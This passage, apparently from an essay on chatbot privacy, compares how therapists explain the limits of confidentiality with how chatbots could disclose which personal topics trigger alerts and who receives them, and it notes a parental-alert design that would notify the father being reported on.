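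Companies could more easily copy how therapists explain the limits of confidentiality. At a first appointment, a good therapist tells the client that the conversation is private unless someone is in serious danger, and says what would happen then. A chatbot could do the same the first time a user raises something personal, naming the subjects that might lead to an alert and who would receive it. The gambler would learn that he can discuss his debts without his wife hearing about them. Researchers could compare users who see this explanation with users who don't, to find out how many stop confiding.

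US states generally require therapists to report suspected child abuse, so a therapist who heard about Amara's father would have to contact child protection staff, whereas the parental alert goes to him.
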